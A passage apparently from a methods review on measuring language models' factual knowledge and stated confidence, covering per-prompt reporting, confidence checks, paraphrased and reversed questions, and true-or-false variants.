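Studies need to report the share of readable replies separately for each model, dataset and prompt. Averaged over prompts, Mistral 7B's share would have been between 60% and 70%, which would have hidden the prompt that produced almost no readable replies. Karmakar and Chatterjee leave out results where the share is below 80%. They also recommend asking for confidence in at least two ways. When they asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, their models remained overconfident on MMLU-Pro, but the size of the overconfidence changed.

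Researchers should also check that stated confidence varies enough to be useful. Cacioli rejects a set of scores if it has fewer than three distinct values or if more than 95% of them fall on the same side of 50%. The second rule suits the small models he tested, but it could wrongly reject a strong model's scores on easy questions, because a model that is right 97% of the time should almost always state confidence above 50%.

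Most importantly, the confidence score and the correctness label must refer to the same answer. Kim and Kang call this the alignment rule, and the perplexities in ComparisonQA do not follow it. Publishing the full replies lets other researchers correct such problems without running the models again.

### Testing knowledge without confidence

A study comparing models' factual knowledge can leave out confidence and test each fact several times. The counts of correct answers mean the same thing for every model and don't require logprobs. This method takes a few more calls per fact.

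Asking the same question in different words shows whether a correct answer depends on the phrasing. Karmakar and Chatterjee did something close to this by varying the instructions around each question. On a school science test, the difference between the best and worst of four prompts was 4.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and 37.0 points for Gemma 3 4B. If a researcher used only one prompt, the measured difference between these models could depend heavily on which one they chose. For a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the difference between prompts reached 91.6 points on a simple sentiment task, which probably reflects trouble with the answer format rather than a lack of knowledge.

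A study can count a fact as known only if the model answers every version of a question correctly. With three versions and four options each, independent guesses would all be right only 1.6% of the time. But a model may repeat the same guess, so the rule protects less against lucky guesses unless the researcher also changes the order of the options and the false alternatives.

Reversed questions test whether a model can use a fact in both directions. The study by Ni and colleagues, for example, includes questions about who a celebrity's parents are and who those parents' child is. One direction is harder than the other, so a study should report them separately and compare models within each direction.

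True-or-false variants test whether a model also rejects the alternatives. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) uses a related method, giving the model positive and negative versions of a claim in separate calls. This exposes a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads, because it will accept both. If a model has to judge each of four options, as in ComparisonQA's second round, random guessing would get all four right 6.25% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing one option. Always answering "true" would never succeed. Every model should take the test on every question, which was not the case in ComparisonQA's second round.
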